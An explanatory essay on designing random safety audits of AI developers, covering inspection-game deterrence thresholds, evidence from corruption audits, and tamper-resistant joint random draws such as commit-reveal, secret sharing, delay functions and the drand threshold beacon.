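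A safety auditor isn't trying to break even on fines. She wants the developer to comply, and another of Avenhaus's models, for arms control, fits that better. Suppose the developer gains d from a violation that nobody detects and suffers a net loss of b from one that the auditor detects. Cheating then brings an average of (1 − P) × d − P × b, and this is below zero when

P > d / (b + d)

The Illinois audit law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. Suppose the developer would face no other penalty. If cheating is worth $250,000, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If cheating is worth $10 million, perhaps because it brings a product out a few weeks earlier, the chance has to be above 91%. For a violation that lasts 19 days out of 351, that takes 44 random visits a year. If getting caught would also cost the developer $99 million in cancelled contracts, the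 threshold for the same violation drops to about 9%, and two visits a year are enough.

The dollar figures other than the fine are invented, and nobody outside the companies has good ones. The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the person who decides to skip a safety test may be a team leader who would never pay the fine. Still, the comparison between 44 visits and two suggests that raising the penalty can do more to deter violations than any affordable increase in inspections. A regulator limited to small fines could, for example, publish every violation so that customers' reactions add to the penalty.

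P here is the chance that the violation leads to a penalty. A violation that the auditor finds but the regulator doesn't act on does not count toward P.

### Announcing the rate

An auditor who depends on surprise should keep her inspection dates secret, but she usually benefits from telling the developer how often she will inspect.

Without an announced inspection policy, the auditor has a reason to slack off once the developer behaves well, because further visits waste her money. The developer knows this, so it can reasonably expect fewer visits and start to cheat a little. Avenhaus shows that false alarms make this worse. The auditor has even less reason to visit an honest developer if the only thing she might find is a false violation, which harms both sides. In his model with false alarms, full compliance is not an equilibrium unless the auditor commits to a policy and credibly announces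 it beforehand.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses the same idea for inspections spread over time. The inspector hands the decision to a "roulette wheel" whose odds everyone can verify. The odds are the same ones she would have used without announcing them, but now she can't quietly stay at home, and the developer's best reply is to comply for as long as inspections remain. She ends up better off, and the developer ends up no worse off than before.

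In theory, the inspector can announce a rate exactly at the threshold, where complying and violating are equally good for the developer, so it has no reason to violate. In practice, she should set the rate well above the threshold, because her estimates of the developer's gains and losses will be rough.

Announcing the number of visits works only if the auditor has to follow through. If she promises 12 visits a year and makes four, the developer learns not to trust her promises. A public random draw commits her to the schedule, because anyone can later check whether she made the visits it selected.

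### Fixed quotas and independent draws

The simplest kind of schedule is a fixed number of visits a year on random dates. Von Stengel's result includes the condition "as long as inspections remain", and under this schedule the visits can run out before the year ends.

Suppose the contract allows the auditor one visit a year, in either the first or the second half, and she can detect a violation only in the half when she visits. Suppose also that the developer gains as much from cheating for half a year as it loses if caught. If she visits in the first half, the developer knows it can cheat in the second without being caught. Her best plan is therefore to favour the second half, visiting in the first with a probability of one third.

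The developer can then cheat straight away, with a one-third chance of getting caught, or comply and watch for the inspector. If she comes early, which happens one time in three, it cheats in the second half at no risk. If she doesn't, it keeps complying. On average, either plan brings the developer a third of what an undetected violation is worth.

Now suppose she tosses a coin at the start of each half-year and visits if it lands heads. She still makes one visit a year on average, but the developer can't predict from the first half whether she will visit in the second. The chance of a visit is always 50%, and the average gain from cheating is zero.

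The difference between the coin and the quota grows with the penalty. If the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating, the coin easily deters the developer. Under the quota, the inspector's best plan is to visit early with probability 1/11, and the developer still gains 1/11 of the value of a violation, on average, by waiting. No fine can remove this gain, because a developer that cheats only after the last visit never risks the fine.

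Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call the argument about waiting for the last inspection faulty, because waiting is not the operator's optimal or equilibrium strategy in any of the games they study. They also solve a game in which only the average number of inspections is fixed, and find that the operator does exactly as well as with a fixed number.

The disagreement seems to come from whether the operator must commit a violation even if the last inspection hasn't happened yet. In the game that Avenhaus and Krieger solve, it must commit one before time runs out, so waiting is risky because the inspector may come at the end. In von Stengel's game, the operator can wait for a safe chance to violate and stay honest if none comes. That seems closer to the position of an AI developer, which would mostly like to save some money or time but can do without the savings.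 Avenhaus and Krieger's result may fit a developer that has already decided to run a secret project this year.

A cap on inspections leaks information in much the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many inspections of certain kinds a country can receive in a year. The OPCW, which carries out these inspections, reported that some countries had reached their limit in some years and that it moved the remaining inspections elsewhere (OPCW, 2015). Once a country reached its limit, its other plants could expect none of these inspections for the rest of the year. A guaranteed minimum also leaks information. If the contract promises at least one visit a year and none has come by December, the developer knows that one will come that month.

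Independent daily draws avoid this. For an average of 12 visits a year, the auditor draws a random number every day and visits if it falls in the lowest 12/365 of the range. The chance of a visit tomorrow is 3.3% whether she came this morning or last came five months ago.

This schedule makes the workload uneven. There will usually be between 6 and 19 visits a year, and about 1 in 20 quarters will have none. An auditor who plans for 12 visits will sometimes need staff for 19, and a developer that has 19 may find it hard to believe that the draw was fair. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that varying numbers make planning difficult, and suggest that officials may prefer plans in which the total differs by at most one from year to year. Such plans are no less effective in their game, but a developer that can wait would gain from them.

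Other measures reduce the problem better. An audit firm that serves six developers from one pool of staff would expect 72 visits a year, and its workload would typically vary by about 12% from the average instead of 28%. The auditor can also announce the yearly audit that the law requires and schedule the random visits separately, so that the legal minimum doesn't affect the draw. If she can sample records from any day since her last visit, a developer that cheats in late December could still be caught in January.

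### Weighting the draw by risk

So far, every record and every day has had the same chance of selection. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating will also be concentrated there.

Suppose again that 10 of the 1,000 training runs have false records, and that 100 of the runs look risky and 900 look harmless. An unweighted sample of 100 has a 65% chance of catching at least one false record, wherever they are. If the auditor instead weights the sample toward the risky group, taking 60 runs from it and 40 from the rest, she is almost certain to catch a developer whose false records are all in the risky group. But if they are all in the harmless-looking group, her chance falls to 37%. A developer that knows the weights will try to make its worst run look harmless, so the weights should be based on features that are hard to disguise,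 such as computing power, and no group should have a weight near zero.

Chemical weapons inspectors have done this for years. The Convention covers many ordinary factories that could in principle switch to making weapons ingredients, far more than OPCW can visit. OPCW gives each plant a relevance score by multiplying factors such as the number of production units, the output, the type of product and whether inspectors have been there before. OPCW (2022) describes how it then sorts each country's uninspected plants into thirds, with the most relevant in Pool A, the next in Pool B and the least relevant in Pool C. The pools' median scores in 2021 were 47, 9 and 1, respectively.

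According to an OPCW presentation on the method it used for 2015, a fifth of that year's inspections were repeat visits. The OPCW drew 85% of the rest from Pool A, 10% from Pool B and 5% from Pool C. If the pools are about the same size, a plant in Pool A is 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in Pool C, but no plant can rule out an inspection.

A plant's chance of selection depended mostly on its pool, and its score had surprisingly little effect within that pool. OPCW (2020) recommended adjusting the calculation to better target the most relevant plants in each pool. OPCW (2023) looked at the plants inspected from 2020 to 2022 and found that the score still had no significant effect on selection within a pool. An AI auditor could probably start with three rough categories and spend little time on a finer score, as long as she checks afterwards which items the draw picked.

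Whoever sets the weights has a lot of power, because skewed weights give a skewed result even when the draw is fair. The Convention's rules require OPCW's staff to select plants at random through "appropriate mechanisms". OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) records that the Director-General introduced the method in 2007 on his own initiative. Member states have argued about parts of it since. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) examines one dispute, over how much the number of plants a country declares should affect its chance of selection. If every country has the same chance, a plant in a country with 10 plants is 100 times as likely to be inspected as one in a country with 1,000. Giving every plant the same chance would send nearly all the inspections to a few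 industrial countries.

AI developers would have the same argument. A company with 40 internal models will want companies weighted equally, while one with four will want models weighted equally. The developers shouldn't settle this themselves, and an auditor paid by one of them isn't well placed to do it, so the decision should fall to the regulator, ideally after hearing from both. The regulator has to publish the weights before anyone knows the random number, because someone who knows the number could adjust the weights slightly to make the draw pick a different site.

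### Whether random audits deter

All of this assumes that organisations respond to the chance of an audit. The best evidence that they do comes from field studies of corruption in local government.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but a randomly chosen group learned before they started building that auditors would definitely come. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages with the normal chance of an audit, about 28% of the money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced that by about eight percentage points.

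That is a large effect, but most of the losses remained even though an audit was certain. Audits don't always find theft, and findings don't always lead to punishment, so the chance of a penalty was well below 100%. Some of the corruption also changed form, with project officials in the audited villages giving more jobs to relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) studies a Brazilian programme that began in 2003. The federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Some of the 1,949 municipalities in the study were chosen more than once, so the researchers could compare places audited before with places facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited places, and legal action against corruption was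 about 20% more likely. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, chiefly legal action.

Neither study compares surprise audits with scheduled ones. Olken's villages knew that the auditors were coming, so his result is about the chance of an audit, not its timing. In Brazil every eligible municipality faced the lottery, so the 8% measures the effect of an audit on the municipalities that had one and excludes any effect of the lottery on the others. One useful similarity between the Brazilian design and an audit of AI records is that the lottery took place after officials had spent the money, when it was too late to spend it differently.

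There are also good reasons to doubt that the numbers would carry over to AI developers. Olken could measure theft by the missing gravel and sand, but nobody has a comparable measure of how often developers break their safety commitments. A modest fall in average corruption is valuable across hundreds of villages, but with only a handful of developers the worry is a single serious violation, and the risk of one is hard to judge from an average. Developers also have far more money and better lawyers than a village head, and they will deal with the same few auditors year after year and learn their habits.

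A similar experiment on whole companies would tell us little. There are only 20 ways to split six developers into a group audited often and a group audited rarely, with three in each. Even if audit frequency had no effect, the three audited often would be the three best behaved one time in 20. Regulators could learn more by randomly varying the inspection rate between sites, models or months within each company and comparing what auditors find. This would underestimate deterrence if staff at the lightly inspected sites heard about the visits elsewhere and became more careful too.

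## Drawing a random number together so that no party controls it

A 3.3% chance of a visit each day deters a developer only if the number that determines whether a visit happens is random. Any party that draws the number alone can redraw until it likes the result, so the three parties need to produce it together, in a way that lets each be sure the others didn't choose it.

### Flipping a coin by telephone

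Blum (1981) solved this problem for two people in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*. In his example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a toss that the other makes and reports over the phone.

In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it, using a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Bob guesses whether her number is odd or even. Alice then sends him the number, and he scrambles it himself to check that she hasn't swapped it. Because Bob can't read the number before he guesses and Alice can't change it afterwards, each has a 50% chance of winning.

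The scrambled number is a commitment. Blum worried that a function that hides even whether a number is odd might not exist, so his full version relies on the difficulty of factoring. Bob multiplies two 80-digit primes and sends Alice the product, n. Alice picks a number, squares it, divides by n and sends Bob the remainder. The remainder has equal numbers of two kinds of square root, so Bob can only guess which kind Alice picked. She can't switch to the other kind after hearing his guess, because knowing a root of each kind would let her work out Bob's primes. Today an ordinary hash can serve as the commitment, with less arithmetic.

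### Three parties and one seed

The same idea works for a developer, an auditor and a regulator. They first publish the rule that will turn the seed into dates, including the inspection rate and any weights. Then they take these steps:

1. Commit. Each party draws a secret 256-bit random number, hashes it together with its own name and the date of the draw, signs the hash and posts it where everyone can see it.
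2. Reveal. Once all three hashes are up, each party posts its number.
3. Check. Anyone can hash each number with the name and date, and compare the result with the hash from step 1.
4. Combine. The parties combine the three numbers by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.
5. Turn the seed into dates. For each day of the year, the parties hash the seed together with the date and read the result as a number. Inspectors visit if it falls in the lowest 12/365 of the range.

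With four binary digits instead of 256, the auditor might draw 1011, the developer 0110 and the regulator 1100. The XOR of the first two is 1101, and the XOR of that with 1100 is the seed, 0001.

If everyone reveals their number, the seed is random as long as one party chose its number at random. Suppose the auditor and the developer collude so that the XOR of their numbers is 1101, and the regulator picks one of the 16 four-bit numbers at random. Each of the regulator's possible numbers gives a different seed, so all 16 seeds are equally likely whatever the colluders chose. The developer gets the same protection if the auditor and the regulator collude against it, which gives it a reason to take part. If it refuses to post a hash, it only gives up that protection, because the others can carry on without it.

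The argument requires the colluders to choose their numbers independently of the regulator's, which is why each hash includes a name. Without the name, the developer could copy the regulator's hash in step 1, wait for the regulator to reveal its number, and then reveal the same number. A number XORed with itself is zero, so the two would cancel out and the seed would be whatever the auditor had picked. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, prevent this copying by hashing each player's number together with the player's account address.

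In this version, the developer learns the seed at the same time as everyone else. That is fine for choosing which committed records to open, or for a draw each morning that decides whether inspectors come that day. But hiding a year of inspection dates from the developer takes a further step.

### The last party to reveal

In Blum's game, Alice learns who has won before Bob does, as soon as she hears his guess. If she has lost, she can hang up and say the line went dead.

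Suppose the developer, the auditor and the regulator hold a draw with a 10% chance of an inspection that day, and they have agreed to leave out any number that its owner fails to reveal. The developer waits until the other two have revealed theirs. It can then compute two seeds, one with its own number and one without. If the seed with its number leads to an inspection and the other doesn't, the developer withholds its number and reports a server failure. Inspectors come only if both seeds lead to an inspection, so the chance drops to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

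This is called the last-revealer attack. If the auditor colludes with the developer and both wait until the regulator has revealed its number, they can reveal both of their own numbers, either one or neither. That gives them four seeds to choose from, and the chance of an inspection falls to 0.1^4, or 0.01%. In general, k colluders who reveal last can reduce the chance from p to p^(2^k).

A hostile regulator can use the same attack to make an inspection more likely. If it reveals last, it can raise the chance from 10% to 19%, or to 34% with one accomplice.

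Starting again with fresh numbers doesn't solve the problem. Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2017) call this hitting the "reset button" in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*. A developer that can claim one crash gets the same 1% as before, and one that can claim several does even better.

With daily draws that average 12 visits a year, a developer that always reveals its number last could cut the visits to about 0.4 a year. It would have to withhold its number on about 12 mornings a year, or roughly 3% of the time. Nobody could prove that any one failure was deliberate, because the missing numbers are never revealed. But outsiders would probably notice the lack of visits, since honest draws have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of producing none in a year.

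Influence over the random number also helps a developer hide false logs from an auditor who checks only a sample. If 50 of the developer's 1,000 logs are false and the auditor draws 20, she has about a 65% chance of drawing at least one false log. If the developer can choose between two such samples, it gets caught only if both contain a false log, and the chance of that is about 42%.

### Ethereum's draw

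The cryptocurrency network Ethereum runs a draw with this weakness every 6.4 minutes. People who deposit money with the network, called validators, take turns adding blocks of transactions and earn fees for doing so. Each 6.4-minute period has 32 turns, and a running random value called RANDAO determines who gets the turns in a later period.

When a validator adds a block, it XORs a hash of its digital signature into RANDAO. Its private key and the period number determine the signature, so it can't choose one that suits it. It can only choose whether to add its block or skip its turn, which leaves RANDAO unchanged. A validator with the last k turns can therefore choose among 2^k results.

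Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, computed the maximum gain from this. Someone with 10% of the deposits could get 10.19% of the turns, and someone with 20% could get 20.68%. These gains are tiny compared with a cut from 10% to 1%. One reason is that someone with 10% of the deposits has the last turn in only one period out of ten. Another is that skipping a turn forfeits the income from that block. In an audit draw, the developer could arrange to be last every time, and it would lose nothing by staying silent unless the rules imposed a penalty.

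The gain also depends on what the turns are worth. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, calculated the gain for several patterns of income. In one, a validator that gets at least five turns in a row earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, because it could then manipulate a price that other traders rely on.

| Share of deposits | Extra income, all blocks worth the same | Extra income, with the bonus |
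|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | about 10% |

The researchers chose the size of the bonus for illustration, so the last column shows only how strongly the incentive can vary.

There is little sign that anyone has used the attack. Alpturer and Weinberg found that validators skipped 0.95% of turns on average over about 18 months, with no significant rise at the end of each period, where a manipulator would skip. Alpturer and Weinberg leave open whether someone could profit without causing such a rise.

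They also assumed that a manipulator skips only its own turns. In *Forking the RANDAO* (2025), Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues studied manipulators that also push other validators' blocks off the chain, and in an online summary of the paper they describe combining the two tactics as the most powerful strategy. A validator with the last turns doesn't need to care about the result, because it can sell the choice to someone else. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working contract for such a sale. An auditor who reveals last could likewise sell the choice to the developer.

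### What Cleve's theorem rules out

A cleverer exchange of messages can't remove the attack completely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered every protocol in which two parties produce a random bit by exchanging messages over r rounds. If the two always agree when both are honest, one of them can shift the chance of some result by at least 1/(8r + 2), just by quitting at the right moment. That is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 points for 100. (If honest parties agree with a probability of only ½ + ε, the bound is ε/(4r + 1).)

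The proof considers the result each party would announce if the other quit. Before the parties exchange any messages, these fallback results are independent, so they match only by chance. By the last message, they always match. Somewhere in between, one party's fallback must therefore become a better predictor of the final result than the other's. That party can check its fallback and quit if it doesn't like the result, which leaves the other with an older one. Cleve defines 4r + 1 cheating strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it.

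Stronger encryption doesn't help, because a party can cheat without breaking it, by following the protocol and then stopping. Adding rounds reduces the possible bias, but slowly. In one protocol that Cleve describes, the parties toss many coins and take the majority, so that a party that quits can spoil only one coin. The possible bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses.

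For larger groups, the theorem applies when at least half the members cheat. Beimel, Omri and Orlov also state this in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*. Cleve notes that when fewer than half cheat, known protocols make the bias negligible under standard cryptographic assumptions. With three parties, a good protocol can therefore stop a developer acting alone from biasing the number more than negligibly, but no protocol of this kind can fully stop two colluders.

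The theorem's limits matter for audits. It assumes that the honest party must announce a random result even after the other quits, that no information comes from outside the group, and that each party has time to compute its fallback before sending its next message. It also shows only that someone can push the result in some direction. The developer may be unable to push the result the way it wants, or may find that this is not worth doing.

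### Making silence unattractive

The simplest remedy is to inspect any developer that hasn't revealed its number by the deadline. Withholding the number then raises the developer's chance of inspection from 10% to 100%, so it has no reason to withhold. If the rule also covers the auditor, the two together can't lower the chance below 10%. Cleve's theorem implies that they can still bias the draw, but under this rule they can bias it only towards more inspections.

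This works because everyone knows which result the developer wants to avoid. The parties also have to agree on who was silent, so they should post their numbers on a public, timestamped page instead of emailing them to one another.

This leads to some unnecessary visits. If the developer's system fails on 1% of mornings, 12 visits a year become about 15.5. A grace period of a few hours would prevent most of these, and a late party can't change its number because it has already committed to it. But for a same-day visit the grace period has to be short, since a developer that has seen the other numbers could use the delay to prepare.

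Checks of records need a harsher rule for silence, because the auditor draws a sample every time, so drawing one is no penalty. Suppose the developer goes silent, and the auditor then uses the seed without the developer's number and opens 40 of the 1,000 logs instead of 20. The developer can see both samples before deciding whether to reveal its number, so it is caught only if both would expose it. Its chance of being caught is about 57%, compared with 65% if it had to reveal. Silence should therefore count as a failed check or oblige the developer to open every log.

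A hostile regulator, or an auditor with a grudge, could abuse the rule by withholding its number whenever it wanted an inspection. To prevent this, a rule that recovers the missing number is better than one that triggers an inspection when a number is missing.

Another way to discourage silence is to require a deposit that each party loses if it doesn't reveal. Mell and colleagues describe an early service, also called Randao, that used such deposits. The deposit has to exceed what a party could gain by changing the result, which could be a large sum in an audit. A developer that would lose $100 million in fines and contracts if caught will give up any smaller deposit once it sees that inspectors are coming. Ferreira and colleagues note that penalties in such schemes don't always outweigh the gains.

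Deposits also tie up money, and parties can lose them through honest failures. For Ethereum, Alpturer and colleagues propose a penalty for skipped turns that is eight times as high for the last turn as for the one seven places earlier. The penalty also rises when several skipped turns come together. They calculate that a large enough penalty would make honesty close to the best strategy for validators with 5% to 10% of the deposits. Small validators, which miss perhaps 1% to 2% of their turns by accident, would pay little because their failures rarely cluster at the end.

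### Recovering a withheld number

A party gains nothing by withholding its number if the others can recover it. With secret sharing, a party splits its number into pieces, called shares, and gives them to several holders. A set number of holders can rebuild the number together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the developer's number is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One holder gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7, its height at x = 0. A holder with only one point can't find the number, because lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Replacing the line with a parabola raises the number of holders needed from two to three. Real schemes use remainders instead of ordinary numbers, so that a single point reveals nothing about the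 developer's number.

If only the three parties hold shares, each can split its number between the other two so that they need both shares to rebuild it. If the developer stops responding, the auditor and the regulator can recover its number and finish the draw. But if the developer and the auditor stop responding together, the regulator has only one share of each of their numbers and can recover neither, which is the limit that Cleve's theorem predicts.

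If a party withholds its number, outside institutions can recover it. Each party could split its number into shares and give them to five institutions, such as courts and universities, any three of which could together recover the number. *RANDAO-based RNG* (Do, Tran and Le, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for Ethereum and describes the trade-off in choosing how many holders are needed for recovery. If too few are needed, a small group of dishonest holders can rebuild everyone's number early, but if too many are needed, a few absent holders can block recovery. The holders must also guard their shares and respond promptly on the day of the draw. A dishonest party could hand out shares that don't match its commitment, so the scheme needs an extra proof that lets each holder check its share on arrival.

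For repeated draws, Mell and colleagues suggest a less demanding measure called a Merlin chain. The developer would pick a random number for 31 December, hash it with the developer's name to get the number for 30 December, hash that to get the one for 29 December, and so on back to 1 January. Before the year starts, it would hash the 1 January number once more and publish the result, which commits it to all 365 numbers. If the developer keeps a copy of the 31 December number at another site, it can rebuild the rest after a crash and can't plausibly claim to have lost one.

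The chain also lets everyone check whether the developer avoided an inspection by withholding its number. Tuesday's number is a hash of Wednesday's, so once the developer reveals Wednesday's number, anyone can compute Tuesday's and see whether it would have led to an inspection. The developer can still withhold a number on the day, so the chain needs to be backed by a penalty, and the recovered number provides evidence for imposing it.

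Timed commitments let the parties recover a withheld number without any outside holders. Each party locks its number in a puzzle that anyone can solve, but only through a long computation. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster. In an example from Mell and colleagues, the puzzle takes at least an hour to solve and the parties reveal their numbers after five minutes, before anyone could have solved a puzzle. If a party doesn't reveal its number, the others can recover it by solving that party's puzzle.

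This assumes that nobody can solve the puzzles much faster than expected. A party that opened the others' puzzles before posting its own could choose its number to produce the result it wanted. The parties also need some assurance that each puzzle contains a number. And if the draw is for a visit the same day, the silent developer learns the result an hour before the inspectors do, which gives it time to prepare.

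### Deciding before anyone knows the result

The last party to reveal its number also can't bias the draw if it has to decide whether to reveal before it can work out the seed. A verifiable delay function can enforce this order, because it takes a long time to compute, even with many computers, but anyone can check the answer quickly. The parties combine their numbers as before, then run the combined number through the function to get the seed. If they have ten minutes to reveal and the function takes an hour, a developer that withholds its number swaps one unknown seed for another, and the chance of an inspection stays at 10% whether it acts alone or colludes with a second party.

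Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the parties no longer have time to compute their fallbacks between messages. The protection depends on correctly estimating how fast anyone can run the computation. A developer with a machine that finishes in nine minutes can attack as before. AI developers are unusually good at obtaining fast hardware, though chips designed for AI wouldn't necessarily speed up a computation that runs one step at a time.

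A delay function slows down every draw, whereas a timed commitment causes a delay only when someone goes silent. Delay functions are also hard to build. According to Do and colleagues, Ethereum's planned version needs a special device, and the network would fall back on plain RANDAO without one. CoinDesk reported in September 2020 that researchers had found a flaw in a protocol meant to supply the function's raw randomness. In October 2026, Alpturer and colleagues still described Ethereum's draw as open to manipulation.

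The parties could get a similar effect by adding a number that nobody can know until after the deadline, such as the output of a public randomness beacon. Ferreira and colleagues use the hash of a future block on a blockchain. If a player doesn't reveal its number, they use its original hash instead, so the lottery never stalls. With the substitute hash alone, the last player could still compare the seeds that would result from revealing its number and from staying silent. The future block prevents that comparison, as long as whoever produces the block isn't colluding with that player.

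*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) still lets the last party choose whether to reveal its number, but makes it hard for a party to arrange to be last. Each party hashes its secret number, hashes the result again and posts the double hash. When everyone has done so, they all post the single hashes, which together determine a random order. The parties then reveal their secret numbers in that order, and any party that fails to reveal its number loses a deposit.

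The method doesn't help much with three parties. If the deposit is too small to matter, the developer comes last a third of the time, so its chance of an inspection falls from 10% to 7% instead of to 1%. Two colluders can still cut that chance to about 3.7%. The method would work much better with a hundred unconnected participants, because each would come last only one time in a hundred. A three-party draw costs only about $4.46 in network fees at late-2024 prices, but Lee and Gee leave formal proofs of the method's security to future work.

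### Choosing a remedy for known institutions

Ethereum validators may be anonymous, and the network has no way to send inspectors to one that skips its turn. It has to rely on safeguards that work without identifying anyone, such as deposits, delay functions and a random order among many participants.

A developer, an auditor and a regulator know each other's identities, sign their messages and can take one another to court. Blum designed his coin-toss protocol for such conditions. A judge can demand all the signed messages and force a party to finish the toss, because Alice or Bob might see the result, dislike it and refuse to finish. Five years later, Cleve showed that messages alone can't remove the advantage of quitting, though a judge can remove it by forcing the party to continue.

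For these three, the best choice is probably to treat the developer's silence as selection for a visit, or as a failed check when the draw is for records. This needs no special hardware or deposit, and it works even if the auditor helps the developer, as long as outside holders can recover the auditor's and the regulator's numbers. Secret sharing suits the auditor and the regulator better than a rule about silence, because neither should be able to trigger or cancel an inspection by going silent. The audit contract should set the deadline, the grace period and the public page where the numbers go. It should also let the developer challenge a finding of silence quickly, because an auditor who controlled the page could otherwise delete the developer's number and claim it never arrived.

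## Using a public source of randomness

The developer, the auditor and the regulator can skip most of these precautions if they take their random number from a public source. They might agree in December that the seed for the next record check will be the value a certain public service publishes at noon on 15 January. None of them contributes a number, so none can withhold one. Cleve's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only groups that receive no information from outside.

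A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a fresh, signed random value at fixed times for anyone to use. The parties could also use the hash of a future block on a blockchain, or dice thrown in front of witnesses. All of these are public, so, like the joint draw, they can't keep a year of audit dates secret on their own.

### Naming the value before it exists

Suppose the parties agree only to use "a value from 15 January" and let the auditor pick which one. A beacon that publishes once a minute produces 1,440 values that day. With an average of 12 visits a year, about one random schedule in 420 has no visits before July. The auditor can expect to find about three such schedules, and can use one to give a developer she favors six months without visits. Her schedule would pass a check, because the signed value is genuine and the calculation is correct.

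She can do the same with a loosely worded rule. If the rule is to hash the value together with the date and the developer's name, she still has to decide whether to write "5 January" or "2027-01-05", and whether the name includes "Inc." Ten such choices, with two options each, give her 1,024 schedules to pick from.

Before the source produces the random value, the parties should publish the source's name, the serial number of the output, and a working program that turns that output into a schedule. They also have to finalize the sampling list and any weights by then.

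The rule needs a fallback in case the source fails. But if the parties agree to use the next value whenever one is missing, whoever runs the beacon can suppress a value they dislike and get a second draw.

### One operator

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known beacon. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each output, or pulse, contains 512 random bits from at least two separate generators, along with a serial number, a time and a signature. It also includes a hash linking it to earlier pulses, so NIST can't quietly replace an old value.

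This protects past values better than future ones. Mell and colleagues, who worked at NIST, acknowledge that the operator can predict and influence coming values. The operator can't set a pulse to an exact number, because the output is a hash, but an insider could compute many possible series in private and publish one in which the noon value helps a friend. NIST's design allows the operator to mix in outside public data, which proves that nobody could have computed a pulse before that data appeared. This limits how far ahead an insider can work, but outsiders still have to trust one institution.

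The Hot Lotto fraud shows how a trusted insider can rig a random draw. Eddie Tipton headed information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the draw for several American states. Verdict, a news site, reports that he rigged the random number generator with a rootkit, a program that hides its own presence, and received a 25-year sentence. Investigators later found code that made the numbers predictable on three dates a year, so tests on other days showed nothing wrong. They caught Tipton because of the suspicious way he and his associates tried to claim the jackpot from a December 2010 draw.

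A rigged audit draw is harder to catch than a rigged lottery, because the developer benefits by avoiding an audit and never has to come forward with a winning ticket, as a lottery cheat does.

### How a threshold beacon works

One remedy is a threshold scheme, which splits the beacon among many operators so that a set number of them must act together to produce each value. The main working example is drand, software run by a group of companies, universities and foundations called the League of Entropy.

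drand's *Cryptography* describes the method. A small version with three operators, any two of whom can produce a value, goes like this:

1. Create a joint key. Each operator draws a random line, as in the secret-sharing example, and gives every operator one point on it. Suppose the lines are 7 + 3x, 2 + 5x and 4 + x. The first operator gets their heights at x = 1, which are 10, 7 and 5, and adds them to make 22. The second gets a total of 31 at x = 2, and the third gets 40 at x = 3. These totals lie on the line 13 + 9x, and its height at zero, 13, is the joint key. No operator has worked out the key, but any two could.
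2. Sign the round number. Each draw, or round, has a serial number, which a public hash function turns into another number, say 2. Each operator multiplies its total by 2 to make a partial signature. The three partial signatures are 44, 62 and 80.
3. Combine. A line through any two of the partial signatures has a height of 26 at zero, which is the joint key times 2. This is the full signature.
4. Hash the full signature. The result is the random value for that round.

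With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 44 by 2 and learn the first operator's share of the key. drand does the arithmetic on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. Anyone can still check the full signature against a public key the operators publish at the start.

In this scheme, an operator can't change the value by staying silent, because any two of the three operators can produce the same value, 26. In the commit-reveal draw, by contrast, leaving out one party's number produced a different seed.

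### What colluding or absent operators can do

Randamu, the company that maintains drand, has described one of its networks as having 21 nodes (the participating computers) and a threshold of 11. If a different operator ran each node, any 11 operators could pool their shares and compute every future value, but 10 would learn nothing. The service would halt if 11 nodes were absent, because only 10 would remain.

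With n operators and a threshold of t, at least t operators must collude to foresee the values, and at least n − t + 1 must be absent to stop them. With 21 operators, raising the threshold from 11 to 15 would make collusion harder, but seven absences would then halt the service. drand requires a threshold above n/2.

According to drand's *Security Model*, even colluders above the threshold can't choose the values, because the key and the round number allow only one valid signature. But knowing a value in advance may be enough to cheat. A developer that learns in December which positions on the list the January draw will select can put its false records in other positions before it commits to the list. An auditor who knows the value early can word the rule so that it misses the false records.

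In a subtler attack, someone who runs one of the 21 nodes knocks 10 of the others offline. The remaining 10 honest nodes then need the attacker's partial signature to reach the required 11. The attacker can collect their partial signatures, compute the value alone and withhold it for a while. The attacker can't alter the value, but could warn a developer that inspectors are coming that day.

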